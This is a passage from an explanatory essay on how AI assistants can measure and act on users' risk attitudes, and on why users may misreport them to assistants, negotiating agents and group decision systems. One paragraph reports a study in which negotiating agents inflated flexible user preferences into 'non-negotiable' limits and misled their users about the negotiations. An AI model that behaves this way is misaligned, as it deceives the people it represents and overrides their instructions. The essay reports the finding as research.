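The participants in Cooper and colleagues' study chose between hypothetical lives, because researchers can't make someone ill or move her to a more equal society. Holt and Laury's subjects made less cautious choices when large prizes were hypothetical than when they were real, so Cooper and colleagues' participants might be even more cautious if their choices were real. This is a guess, because nobody can run the comparison.

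One substitute is to make the answers consequential, meaning that they may influence a real decision. The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves set out the conditions for this in 2007. Suppose a health service tells respondents that each yes vote makes it more likely to fund a risky new treatment. If the survey asks only that one yes-or-no question, respondents have no reason to vote against their own preference.

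But a single vote shows only whether a person accepts one particular risk, and a utility curve needs many answers. Once an agency combines several answers into a curve, respondents may be able to gain by exaggerating some of them. They also have to believe that the agency will listen. Even if they do, one person among 300 has little influence and therefore little reason to think hard.

Another substitute pays people according to how their answers compare with other people's. The best-known method is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Her own answer then earns:

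score = ln(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share)

An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the geometric mean of people's predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions. People can expect a higher score from answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who would accept a one-in-ten risk expects acceptance to be more common than the rest of the group predicts.

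For example, suppose everyone believes that either 60% or 30% of a large group would accept the risk, and at first considers the two equally likely. A person who would accept it herself now puts the chance of the higher figure at 67%, and a person who would refuse puts it at 36%. If all the others answer honestly, these are their expected scores:

| Respondent | Score if she says "accept" | Score if she says "refuse" |
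|---|---|---|
| Would accept | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| Would refuse | −0.14 | 0.03 |

Both do better by telling the truth, but at £1 a point honesty earns only about 17p more than lying, which is too little to stop anyone with a stake in the result from lying. The argument also holds only if everyone starts from the same beliefs and the other respondents are honest. The method needs a large group answering the same question, so it cannot help an assistant with one user. It also rewards people for reporting what they think they would choose, which may differ from what they would actually choose.

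Designers can also check answers to hypothetical questions against behaviour. Cooper and colleagues suggest comparing the public's existing decisions with those the measured utilities would recommend. A mismatch would be a reason not to rely on the answers alone, though it would not show which of the two was wrong.

### Whether an AI agent should copy its user's attitude

Even with an accurate measurement of Maya's ρ, the assistant may be wrong to act on it. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two kinds of AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude chosen or restricted by its developer, and the user picks from a menu of such tools.

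The disagreement is partly about why risk attitudes matter. A cautious client might learn that her financial adviser staked her retirement savings on a wild bet and won. She has lost nothing if caution was only her strategy for getting money, but the adviser has wronged her if she also cares about not having her savings put at risk. The view that people care about the risk itself favours copying their risk attitudes into the AI system's objective.

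The idea that an agent speaks for its user also supports giving it the user's risk attitude. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in Maya's name would represent her badly if it took chances she would never take. The argument is weaker for an agent that people treat as an expert, since patients do not expect a doctor to order every test an anxious person might want.

One argument against copying a user's risk attitude is that some attitudes are unreasonable. A self-driving car should not cut across lanes just because its owner does. Developers may share moral and legal responsibility for what their agents do, which gives them a reason to limit the risks those agents take. Finally, a user's attitudes can conflict with one another. For example, someone who avoids risk in each separate investment may end up with much less money in retirement, which she also wanted to avoid.

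Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the cost of caution with a broker's model portfolios. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one. But the aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44%, compared with 14% for the conservative one, and an investor who needed her money during that loss might not regret having chosen the conservative portfolio.

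A developer can also compromise between the two models by copying the user's attitude within limits, or by starting from a default and letting the user's behaviour shift it a little. Clatterbuck and colleagues see considerable strengths in the off-the-shelf tool, partly because they doubt that anyone can measure individual attitudes well enough for a proxy. They advise against relying on choices between hypothetical lotteries, which are inconsistent across methods and often fail to predict real choices. They expect an AI system's measurements to be even less valid than those from laboratories, because the system probably will not pay users based on one of their choices, as laboratories do.

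They propose starting instead with a self-rating from 0 to 10. The answer places the user in one of five classes, and the agent later adjusts within each area of life. For an international flight, someone who answers 0 or 1 would arrive six hours early, someone who answers 4 to 6 would arrive three hours early, and someone who answers 9 or 10 would arrive one hour early.

Self-ratings are easy to use, but they have no units, so an expert has to decide that a rating of 2 means four hours. Much of the resulting risk attitude therefore comes from the expert rather than the user.

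The objection about payment is also easier to overcome than Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest, because an assistant that handles real offers can act on the user's answers. It could ask Maya on Monday what she would do with each of twenty offers that might arrive that week, and then follow her instructions for the one that does. This resembles the sealed envelope in Johnson and colleagues' method, and it measures her attitude in the setting where the assistant will use it. It would not work for a pension, because she makes few decisions about it and learns the results decades later.

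A menu of tools also measures the user's risk attitude. When a user chooses among three portfolios and the broker invests her money accordingly, she is choosing among gambles and receives the one she picks, so she has no reason to pick one she likes less. However, a choice among only three options places her ρ within a wide range. The two models therefore differ mainly in how finely they measure the user's attitude and who sets the limits.

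### Giving a language model a chosen attitude

Many AI agents run on language models, which have their own risk attitudes by default. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of changing these attitudes in six small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The simplest method was to tell the model to be bold or cautious. On a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 without such an instruction, 44.6 when told to be aggressive and 15.9 when told to be cautious. The other models' scores moved in the same directions, some by much less. Such an instruction can make a model more careful, but it does not specify a particular value of ρ, such as 0.5.

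Next, Wang and colleagues put up to 40 sample choices into the prompt and asked the model to choose in the same way. More examples did not improve its choices. Model size may explain this, since Kim and colleagues found that much larger models could learn a simulated person's ρ from examples in the prompt.

Further training worked best. Wang and colleagues picked a target utility function, used it to generate choices between pairs of lotteries, and trained the models on those choices. The better of their two training methods, direct preference optimisation, makes a model more likely to give the preferred option and less likely to give the rejected one than before training. The trained models matched the target's choices in 85% to 98% of new pairs. Because the target's choices included random noise, even a perfect copy would have matched only 94% to nearly 100% of them.

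These figures overstate how precisely the training sets an attitude. People with very different values of ρ agree about many pairs of lotteries, so a model can match most choices without having the intended ρ. The new attitude also carried over only partly to other subjects. On a questionnaire about five areas of life, models trained to have different attitudes differed most about money and much less about health, ethics, recreation and social life. This may be an advantage for an assistant that only handles money, because people's attitudes also vary a lot from one area to another.

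Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured recent models' default risk attitudes. In one experiment, nine models chose between sure amounts and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Each model chose for itself, for another AI system, and for a human whose preferences it had to estimate. Because of the spacing of the sure amounts, a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 tokens counts as risk neutral.

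| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |

Four of the nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, did not meaningfully distinguish between the recipients. The others were more cautious for a human, but apparently not cautious enough. A person with a ρ between 0.3 and 0.5, the range typical of Holt and Laury's subjects, would value this gamble at 5.0 to 7.4 tokens. Every model's estimate was above this range, so an assistant built on any of them might take chances that many of its users would refuse.

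Successive OpenAI models made choices that were steadier and closer to risk neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the expected payment, which is the same however the question is worded. Claude Opus 5 was the exception among the four leading models they tested for steadiness. Its certainty equivalent varied with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens when they repeated the same question, compared with at most 0.03 for the others. It also shifted by up to 1.5 tokens when they changed how the question was presented.

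A model whose risk attitude is consistent at one level of stakes may have a different attitude at another. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from being risk neutral to giving up about 8% of that value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up about 10% to 24%. An owner who tested an agent with $1,000 and then gave it her life savings would find it more cautious than she expected. A developer who trains a model to a chosen ρ would therefore need to test it across all the stakes at which it will act.

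If newer models do calculate expected values, a designer may not need to train the attitude into them. The language model could estimate the possible outcomes and their chances, and ordinary software could apply Maya's stored utility function and pick the best option. Changing her ρ would then mean changing one number, which she could inspect. This approach suits financial offers, where the outcomes are amounts of money. It is less suitable for deciding how blunt an email should be, because the assistant would first need her utilities for the recipient's possible reactions.

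## Misreporting to an AI system that acts for one person

If an assistant uses Maya's stored ρ to decide on the offers she receives, she has a reason to report ρ honestly even without being paid for the interview, because she has to live with the assistant's decisions. But she may gain by lying if a developer adjusts her report before the assistant uses it, or if the assistant bargains with someone who profits from her caution.

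### Why honesty can be best without payment

Suppose the assistant picks from a fixed set of options and maximises the expected value of whatever utility function Maya reports. Let u be her true utility function and v a false one. If she reports u, the assistant picks option A, and if she reports v, it picks option B. Both come from the same set, and A has the highest expected utility in that set according to u. Therefore:

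expected u(A) ≥ expected u(B)

No false report can get her anything better than A, so the procedure is incentive compatible.

The proof fails if Maya and the assistant disagree about the odds. If the assistant thought the coin had a 70% chance of landing heads, she would have to report a ρ of 0.74 to make it value the £100 toss at £25. The proof also fails if a person's preferences don't fit the form the assistant accepts. Omar's caution comes from pessimism about odds, so his honest ρ is 0. If he reported that, the assistant would take the toss for him, although he prefers the £40. He does better by reporting 0.5, which makes the assistant value every gamble between one prize and nothing exactly as he does.

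Even when the proof holds, the incentive is weak, because many false reports lead to the same decisions. In the choice between £40 and the toss, every ρ above 0.24 gets Maya the £40. If she expected no other offers, she would have no reason to report 0.5 instead of 0.3 or 0.9.

A precise answer matters more when the offers vary more. Suppose the sure sum could be anything from £0 to £100, with every amount equally likely. If Maya reports 0.3, the assistant values the toss at £37 instead of £25, so it wrongly chooses the toss whenever the sure sum falls between those values. That happens 12% of the time and lowers the value of such an offer to her by about 97p. The variation in offers plays the same role as the random draw in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, and the penalty for a moderate lie is similarly small.

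### A developer who moderates the reports

A developer who worries about reckless users may pull every report towards a typical value. Suppose the assistant uses the average of the reported ρ and a population value of 1. Another user, Ines, has a true ρ of 0.4 and values the toss at £31.50. If she reports 0.4, the assistant acts on 0.7 and values the toss at £9.90, so it would accept £20 instead of the toss, against her wishes. If she reports −0.2, the average is 0.4 and the assistant does what she wants.

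More generally, let w be the weight on the report and m the population value. Then:

ρ used = w × report + (1 − w) × m

best report = m + (ρ − m)/w

Users therefore exaggerate their distance from the population value by a factor of 1/w. If the developer gave Ines's report a weight of 0.1, she would report −5.

If every user knows the rule and reports this way, the developer can work out each true ρ by averaging the report with 1. The developer loses no information, but the moderation has no effect. If the developer moderated the recovered values again, users would adjust their reports again. Ines would report −1.4, and then −3.8 in the round after that.

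The developer does lose information if only some users know the rule, because a report of 0.4 could then come from an honest user whose ρ is 0.4 or a strategic user whose ρ is 0.7. The honest user values the toss at more than three times as much as the strategic user does. Restricting the form to values from 0 to 1 would also lose information, because everyone with a true ρ of 0.5 or less would report 0. That includes the range from 0.3 to 0.5, where Holt and Laury's estimates centred.

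A user who guesses the rule wrongly can end up with an assistant that suits her worse than one that ignored her:

| What Ines believes | Her report | ρ the assistant uses | Its value for the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | −0.2 | 0.4 | £31.50 |
| No adjustment | 0.4 | 0.7 | £9.90 |
| The population value is 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | £13.80 |
| Her report has a weight of only a quarter | −1.4 | −0.2 | £56.10 |

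In the last case, the assistant would turn down a guaranteed £50 for a gamble that she values at £31.50. The developer introduced the rule to prevent recklessness, but here it makes the assistant more willing to take risks than its user is.

Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, analyse the same problem for an AI system that searches for the option with the highest reported utility minus a penalty chosen by the system's designer. A user who knows the penalty and the options, and can report any utility function, can cancel the penalty by adding it to her true utility.

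Their example of writing an email shows how this goes wrong when the user does not know the options. She reports how much weight she gives to humour and to professionalism, and the system penalises humour. If only a funny and a professional email were possible, she would have to claim a weight above 0.8 on humour to get the funny one. Suppose her true weight is 0.79. Unknown to her, the system can also write an email that is fully professional and half as funny, which she would like best. To get it, she would have to understate her weight on humour as about 0.71. If she exaggerates instead, she gets either the purely funny email or one that is mediocre in both respects.

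Users with unusual preferences can also avoid the assistant altogether. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models this decision and finds that people with less typical preferences are less likely to delegate to an AI system. A developer who estimated the population value from the remaining users would see less variety in preferences than exists, which could make the moderation look more justified than it is.

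### Bargaining over a fixed sum

Now suppose nobody adjusts Maya's report, but the assistant also negotiates for her. She and a business partner have to agree on how to divide £100, and they get nothing if they fail. John Nash proposed in 1950 that they should choose the division with the highest product of utilities, each measured relative to that person's utility without a deal. Maya can gain by changing the shape of the curve she reports, but not by multiplying all her numbers by ten, because that leaves the chosen division the same.

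Let x be Maya's share of the whole, and let the two utilities be x^a and (1 − x)^b. The exponent a is 1 − ρ, so a lower a means more risk aversion. The best division maximises x^a(1 − x)^b, or equally its logarithm, a·ln x + b·ln(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives a/x = b/(1 − x), and therefore:

x = a/(a + b)

Maya's a is 0.5. If her partner is risk neutral, his b is 1, and she gets a third of the money, £33.33. If she claims to be risk neutral too, she gets £50. Her caution reduces her share under the formula because a 1% larger share raises her utility by only 0.5%, but his by 1%.

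Her share rises with a, whatever b is, so if the rules only allow people to report risk aversion or risk neutrality, her best report is always a = 1. The same holds for her partner. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that with one divisible good everyone does best to report a straight utility curve, so the parties split the good equally. This result rests on a more general one. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved that when two people bargain under Nash's solution, a person gets a better outcome as she becomes less risk averse. Yakar Kannai found that when there are several goods and people's rankings of the bundles are publicly known, they do best to report the least concave utility function that fits their ranking.

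If people can also lie about which goods they prefer, the outcome is harder to predict. Sobel (1981) proved in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that one equilibrium outcome is the division a market would produce if both people had equal incomes and acted on their true preferences. False reports can therefore still lead to a division that reflects what people want. But other equilibria exist, and Sobel's result does not determine which one the parties will reach.

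An assistant that had only the reports from such a bargain would learn almost nothing about risk attitudes, since everybody would appear risk neutral. Misreporting also favours whoever can misreport the most. Maya's partner reports honestly because his curve is already straight, and his share falls from £66.67 to £50 when Maya misreports hers.

Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, asks why someone willing to lie would stop at claiming to be risk neutral. If people may also claim to be risk seeking, no single report is best in every situation. Gómez assumes that when the reported curves make gambling attractive to both people, a coin toss decides who gets the whole £100. Any division that both people truly like at least as much as this toss can then be an equilibrium. Maya values the toss at £25 and her partner values it at £50, so she could end up with anything from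 £25 to £50. Whoever commits to a report first can choose the division. If her partner moves first and claims to be a keen gambler, he can hold her to £25. An honest report guarantees her at least £25 under Nash's solution, which gives everyone at least half of their reported utility range.

### When caution helps a bargainer

People do not always gain by claiming to be less risk-averse than they are. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risk aversion can be an advantage when a deal might leave a person worse off than no deal.

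For example, suppose Maya owns £100, and a client offers her a fee to take over a risk. If a coin lands tails, she loses her £100 but keeps the fee. The client is risk neutral and values the arrangement at £90. Under Nash's solution, a risk-neutral supplier would get a fee of £70, and Maya would get about £72.70, because she needs more compensation for the risk. If she claimed a ρ of 1, the fee would rise to about £75.30. Her best lie is now to overstate her risk aversion, the opposite of her best lie in the division of £100, so an analyst who did not know what she expected to bargain over could not correct for it.

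*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* challenges the usual link between boldness and bargaining strength even for simpler deals, calling it "highly fragile". The link can disappear when one bargainer is more risk averse than another over almost all amounts, but not all. Negotiations also rarely follow Nash's formula. Osborne studied a simple model in which each bargainer is uncertain about the other, and found that a person may want to appear more risk averse than he is.

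### What AI negotiators do with a report

A user can gain by misreporting her risk attitude only if what she reports affects how the assistant negotiates. Recent experiments suggest that stated prices have more effect than stated attitudes. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then traded for them without further instructions. In the market whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

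Some employees asked for tough negotiating and others for friendly negotiating. Sellers who asked for toughness got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that difference came from their asking prices, which averaged about $26 higher. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of the tough instructions on sale prices, and buyers who asked for toughness did not pay significantly less. This was a small market of colleagues, so an effect may have gone undetected. The higher asking prices may have been honest.

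Nash's formula suggests why misreporting a price might earn someone more than misreporting their risk attitude. If two risk-neutral people divide £100 and Maya's agent claims that she can get an amount d elsewhere, the formula gives her (100 + d)/2. Each pound the agent adds to the true amount earns her another 50p, as long as the other side believes the claim and the two still reach a deal.

A more basic problem is that a short interview can misrepresent even an honest user. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees gave away books through AI agents after a five-minute chat about their reading. They had little reason to lie about their taste in books, but the agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their own on only 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% that guessing would produce. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people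 they represented.

The agent may also exaggerate on its own. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent had only a written description of its user's preferences, and in others it could consult a simulated user. Agents that could consult a user got payouts 13.7% higher on average, but they also presented flexible preferences as fixed limits in 17.35% of runs, compared with 2.92% for agents with only the description. One user described a price as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the price was "non-negotiable".

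This habit had almost no relationship with payouts, whereas the opening offer typically had a correlation of 0.39 with them. If a user inflates her demands to get a tougher agent, the agent may therefore inflate them again, which could lose her the deal. In 14.3% of runs with a user present, the agent also misled the user, most often by misreporting the negotiations. The proof that honesty is best assumes that the assistant serves its user faithfully, and an agent that misleads its user violates that assumption regardless of the counterparty. Pan and colleagues used simulated users, though, and real people might notice such behaviour or respond to it differently.

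*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites experiments by Imas and colleagues in which results still varied substantially with the person the agent represented. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models bargained conservatively and accepted most offers. A user with such an agent could end up overstating her demands just to get it to bargain with ordinary firmness.

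Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that what people tell their shopping agents about themselves also becomes a source of information for sellers. If a seller can tell from an agent's behaviour that its user is anxious about missing out, being honest with the agent costs her money even if it never reveals her ρ.

### Publishing the rule

Telling users how the developer adjusts their reports would prevent the errors in Ines's table. She would report −0.2 and get the assistant she wants. But the developer could get the same result by using honest reports unadjusted, which would spare users the arithmetic. Economists call this the revelation principle: if people respond to a rule by misreporting in a predictable way, a designer can build the misreporting into the rule and let them tell the truth.

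In Crawford and Varian's analysis, people lie in a negotiation because they know the rule, so publishing it would not stop them. The revelation principle suggests that the assistant could instead negotiate for everyone as if they were risk neutral, and use each person's true ρ only for that person's own gambles. Maya would get £50 by reporting 0.5, so she would have no reason to lie to her assistant. However, an assistant that told her partner she was risk neutral would be deceiving him on her behalf. It could avoid this by declining to discuss her risk attitude, or both sides could agree to split the money equally.

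### Limiting actions instead of reports

A developer who wants to prevent recklessness can limit the assistant's options without altering the user's report. For example, the developer might forbid the assistant to stake more than a tenth of a user's savings. The proof still applies because it works for any fixed set of options. Ines can report 0.4 and get the best permitted option.

A floor on ρ also leaves honesty optimal for choices between a sure sum and a simple gamble. Suppose the assistant treats any report below 0.3 as 0.3. Ines gets exactly what she reports. Someone with a ρ of 0.1 gets 0.3, and no lie would bring her closer to her own attitude. Of the two compromises that Clatterbuck and colleagues consider, then, only the default that shifts towards the report rewards exaggeration.

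The limits must not depend on the risk tolerance a person reports. If a broker offered its riskiest products only to clients who claimed a high tolerance for risk, a cautious client who wanted one of those products would have a reason to overstate her tolerance.

Another option is to let the user overrule the assistant, so that she can correct a decision without distorting her report. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) suggests that overruling can lead to worse outcomes. In its experiment, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI system as adviser, coach or delegate. The AI system's proposals created more total value than people's own, but people often changed or ignored its advice. There was only suggestive evidence that people who delegated did better.

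### Making the same report govern the user's own gambles

A lie that helps a user in a negotiation can hurt her if the assistant also uses it for her other decisions. Suppose Maya claims a ρ of 0 to raise her share of the £100 from £33.33 to £50. When she has to choose between £40 and the coin toss, the assistant takes the toss, which is worth only £25 to her. The lie costs her £15 there and gains her £16.67 in the negotiation. In utility, she loses 1.32 and gains 1.30, so if she expects one negotiation and one such choice, lying leaves her slightly worse off.

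But she can tell a smaller lie. If she reports 0.25, the assistant still takes the £40, so she loses nothing, and her share of the £100 rises to £42.86. A single offer deters only lies that cross its threshold, which here is 0.24.

A range of offers penalises smaller lies too. Suppose again that each offer is a choice between the toss and a sure sum anywhere from £0 to £100, that Maya considers each occasion separately, and that she cannot claim to be risk seeking. Her best report then depends on how many offers she expects for each negotiation:

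| Offers per negotiation | Maya's best report (true ρ is 0.5) | Her share of £100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | £50 |
| 4 | 0.26 | £43 |
| 10 | 0.42 | £37 |
| 50 | 0.48 | £34 |

Her best report is never fully honest, however many offers she expects, because a small enough lie always gains her more in the negotiation than it loses her in her own gambles. The gain from a small lie is proportional to its size, while the loss grows roughly with the square of its size. This remedy suits an assistant that invests often and rarely negotiates, but it would do little to reduce misreporting to one that mostly negotiates.

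People may also keep exaggerating after a designer has removed every reason to. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people persistently shaded their bids even when bidding truthfully was strictly their best strategy, and looks for ways to present the information that would lead them to choose better. An assistant could show Maya what it would do with her recent offers under the ρ she has just entered. She would then see that a report of 0 makes it turn down the £40.

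## Misreporting to an AI system that acts for many people

A user who lies to her own assistant gets decisions that fit the lie instead of her real preferences. When one AI system makes a single decision for many people, each of them may gain by misreporting, because a false report can move the decision towards what she actually prefers. Suppose a pension scheme uses an AI system to choose one investment policy for three members, Ana, Ben and Carla. The system asks each member for their utilities on a common scale, from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best, and picks the policy with the highest total. This total is a shared objective, meaning one built from several people's reports.

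| Member | Cautious | Middle | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Carla | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

### Exaggeration when the system adds up utilities

If all three are honest, the system picks Middle, which is worth 0.6 to Ana. If she reports 0 for Middle, its total falls to 1.7 and the system picks Cautious, which is worth 1 to her. The true total value of the chosen policy falls from 2.3 to 1.8, and Ben ends up with the policy he likes least.

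Ana can misstate her risk attitude while keeping her true ranking of the policies. Any report below 0.1 for Middle is enough, so she could report 0.05. Her true utility of 0.6 means that she would refuse to exchange Middle for a gamble between Cautious and Bold unless the chance of Cautious was above 60%. A report of 0.05 means that she would accept a 6% chance of Cautious and a 94% chance of Bold. The system would conclude that she is reckless, although she lied to get the safest policy. The common scale prevents her from multiplying all her numbers by ten, but it can't prevent her from misreporting her risk attitude.

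The others can exaggerate too. Carla can protect Middle by reporting 0 for Cautious, and Ben can protect it by reporting 1 for Middle. If all three exaggerate, the totals are 1, 2 and 1, so Middle wins again. Nobody can then do better by changing only their own report.

The system now makes the right decision, but it has three false risk attitudes on record. Suppose it later has to choose between Cautious and an even chance of Middle or Bold. The true totals are 1.8 for Cautious and 1.65 for the gamble. With the exaggerated reports, they are 1 and 1.5, so the system chooses the gamble.

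### Strategyproof rules for rankings and for utilities

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn people's rankings into a chance for each option. Two simple rules of this kind are strategyproof. In the first, the organiser draws one ballot at random and chooses its top option. In the second, she draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. A lie in that vote can change the result only from the option the liar prefers to the one she likes less.

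Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of two kinds of rule. In one kind, a single person's ballot determines the outcome, and in the other, only two fixed options can ever win. He considered such mixtures "grossly defective" for making community decisions.

The pension example shows why. If the system picks one member at random and follows her preference, each policy has a one in three chance, and the expected total utility is 1.7, compared with 2.3 for Middle. The random draw is worth 0.53 to Ana, 0.57 to Ben and 0.60 to Carla, while Middle is worth 0.6, 0.7 and 1 to them, so all three would rather have Middle for certain. Gibbard showed that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule can avoid lotteries that everyone would exchange for another lottery only if it makes one person a permanent dictator.

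Voting on a random pair does better here. Middle beats both other policies and Cautious beats Bold, so the expected total is 2.13. But if all three members had the same favourite, the random pair would leave it out a third of the time. By Gibbard's result, a strategyproof rule that never chooses an option when everybody prefers another must draw one person, with fixed chances, and choose that person's favourite. Economists call this a random dictatorship.

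A rule that uses reported utilities can do no better than one that uses rankings, even though rankings contain no information about risk attitudes, if the rule must also choose any option that everyone likes best. Aanund Hylland proved this in an unpublished paper of 1980. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) gave a simpler proof, in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, that random dictatorships are again the only possibility. John Hegeman found an unjustified step in their proof, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) replaced it in an erratum. A system that uses a random dictatorship needs to know only each person's favourite option, so it has no use for anyone's risk attitude.

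Random dictatorship also misses compromises. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who all have different favourites but the same second choice. Random dictatorship never picks that second choice, however much everyone likes it. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) makes the same criticism and adds that the results vary a great deal from one draw to the next.

There are a few ways around Hylland's theorem, but most are narrow. If people can't perceive differences in utility below some fixed size, strategyproof rules other than random dictatorship exist, but Dutta and colleagues show that these approach random dictatorship as that size shrinks. When people may be indifferent between options, the person drawn as dictator can leave ties for someone else to break. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), the only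 reasonable strategyproof rules in that case are weak random dictatorships.

A more general solution is to give up the guarantee that a unanimous favourite wins. The system could draw one member at random and run a responsive lottery on her reported utilities. Her report matters only if she is drawn, and the lottery then depends on her report alone, so every false report leaves her worse off. With the spherical rule, the expected total in the pension example is 1.86, which is higher than if the system chose the drawn member's favourite, because the lottery often picks the middle policy. The system also learns everyone's risk attitude.

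| Rule, with honest reports | Chances of Cautious, Middle and Bold | Expected total utility | Strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0%, 100%, 0% | 2.30 | no |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 33%, 67%, 0% | 2.13 | yes |
| Spherical rule for a random member | 35%, 44%, 20% | 1.86 | yes |
| Favourite of a random member | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.70 | yes |

The drawback is that if all three members had Carla's utilities, the spherical rule would give them their shared favourite only 55% of the time. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) prove in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* that any incentive compatible voting rule that satisfies a certain continuity condition must depend only on how people rank the options. The spherical rule must violate that condition, since it is incentive compatible and also depends on how strong people's preferences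 are.

### How the value of a second choice affects honesty

Gibbard's strict definition requires that nobody could gain by lying, whatever their utilities. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, instead asks which people would have a reason to lie. One of his rules chooses an option for certain if a majority ranks it first, and otherwise picks at random, with equal chances, from all the options that somebody ranks first.

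In the pension example, each policy is somebody's favourite, so honest ballots lead to a draw among all three. The draw is worth 0.53 to Ana. If she pretends that Middle is her favourite, it has a majority and she gets 0.6. In general, let u be the utility of her second choice, with her favourite at 1 and her last choice at 0. The draw is then worth (1 + u)/3 to her, and honesty is best if

(1 + u)/3 ≥ u, or u ≤ 0.5

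With more options, Lederer's condition requires the gap between a person's first and second choices to be at least as large as the sum of the gaps between her second choice and each lower one.

Ana, Ben and Carla value their second choices at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so none of them meets the condition. Risk-averse people often won't, because being risk averse means assigning a high utility to middling outcomes. If the three options were £0, £50 and £100 for everyone in the group, only risk-neutral or risk-seeking people would meet it. In a case like Ana's, though, the lie does no harm, because it moves the group to the compromise and raises the total from an expected 1.7 to 2.3.

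Lederer also proves a limit on truthful rules when people may barely distinguish between their two favourites. Suppose 90 out of 100 people rank the same option first, and the gap in value between a person's first and second choices may be as small as 1% of the gap between their second and third. A rule that gives such people no incentive to misreport, and never picks an option when everybody prefers another, can't guarantee the 90 people's favourite more than a 92% chance of being chosen.

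Another common standard is to choose any option that would beat each of the others in a majority vote. With three options, Lederer shows that such a rule can be truthful for people whose second choice lies exactly halfway between their first and last. With four or more, no such rule can be truthful for any set of utility functions that treats the options and voters in a minimally symmetrical way.

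### Strategic feedback in reward learning

Kleine Buening and colleagues study what happens when labellers, the people whose comparisons train an AI system, try to steer the result. They assume that each labeller's reward for an output is a weighted sum of the output's features, and that the developer estimates each labeller's weights and then maximises the average reward.

Suppose the first of two labellers cares only about how detailed an answer is, and the second only about how friendly it is. Answer A scores ½ on both features, and answer B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on friendliness. The honest totals are 1 for A and ¾ for B, so the system gives answer A, which is worth ½ to the first labeller. If she pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail, the reported total for A falls to ½ while B's stays at ¾. The system then gives answer B, which is worth ¾ to her and nothing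 to the second labeller.

Examples like this show that two existing methods are not strategyproof: Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises the total reward under cautious estimates, and MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller. In the worst case for Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single labeller who strongly disagrees with everyone else claims to care about a feature that matters to nobody. The trained system then produces almost no total reward, even though a very good system was possible.

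Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total. They treat the labellers as voters and apply an earlier theorem by Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance must either always follow one voter or choose between only two options. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from the method, not from errors in its estimates.

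They then propose a method that avoids this bound under stronger assumptions:

1. Estimate each labeller's weight on every feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

Using the median instead of the average limits what a labeller can gain by exaggerating. If three people's weights on a feature are 1, 3 and 8, the average is 4 and the median is 3. If the third person reports 20 instead of 8, the average doubles, but the median stays at 3.

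The guarantee assumes that the system can set the average level of each feature independently, so that giving more detail never requires being less friendly. Each feature is then a separate question with its own median. Investment policies don't meet this assumption, because raising the chance of one lowers the chance of the others. The median utilities of Cautious, Middle and Bold are 0.8, 0.7 and 0, so a median rule would choose Cautious. Carla could get Middle instead by reporting 0 for Cautious, which would lower its median to 0. The assumption therefore fails in the kind of trade-off for which a system needs people's risk attitudes.

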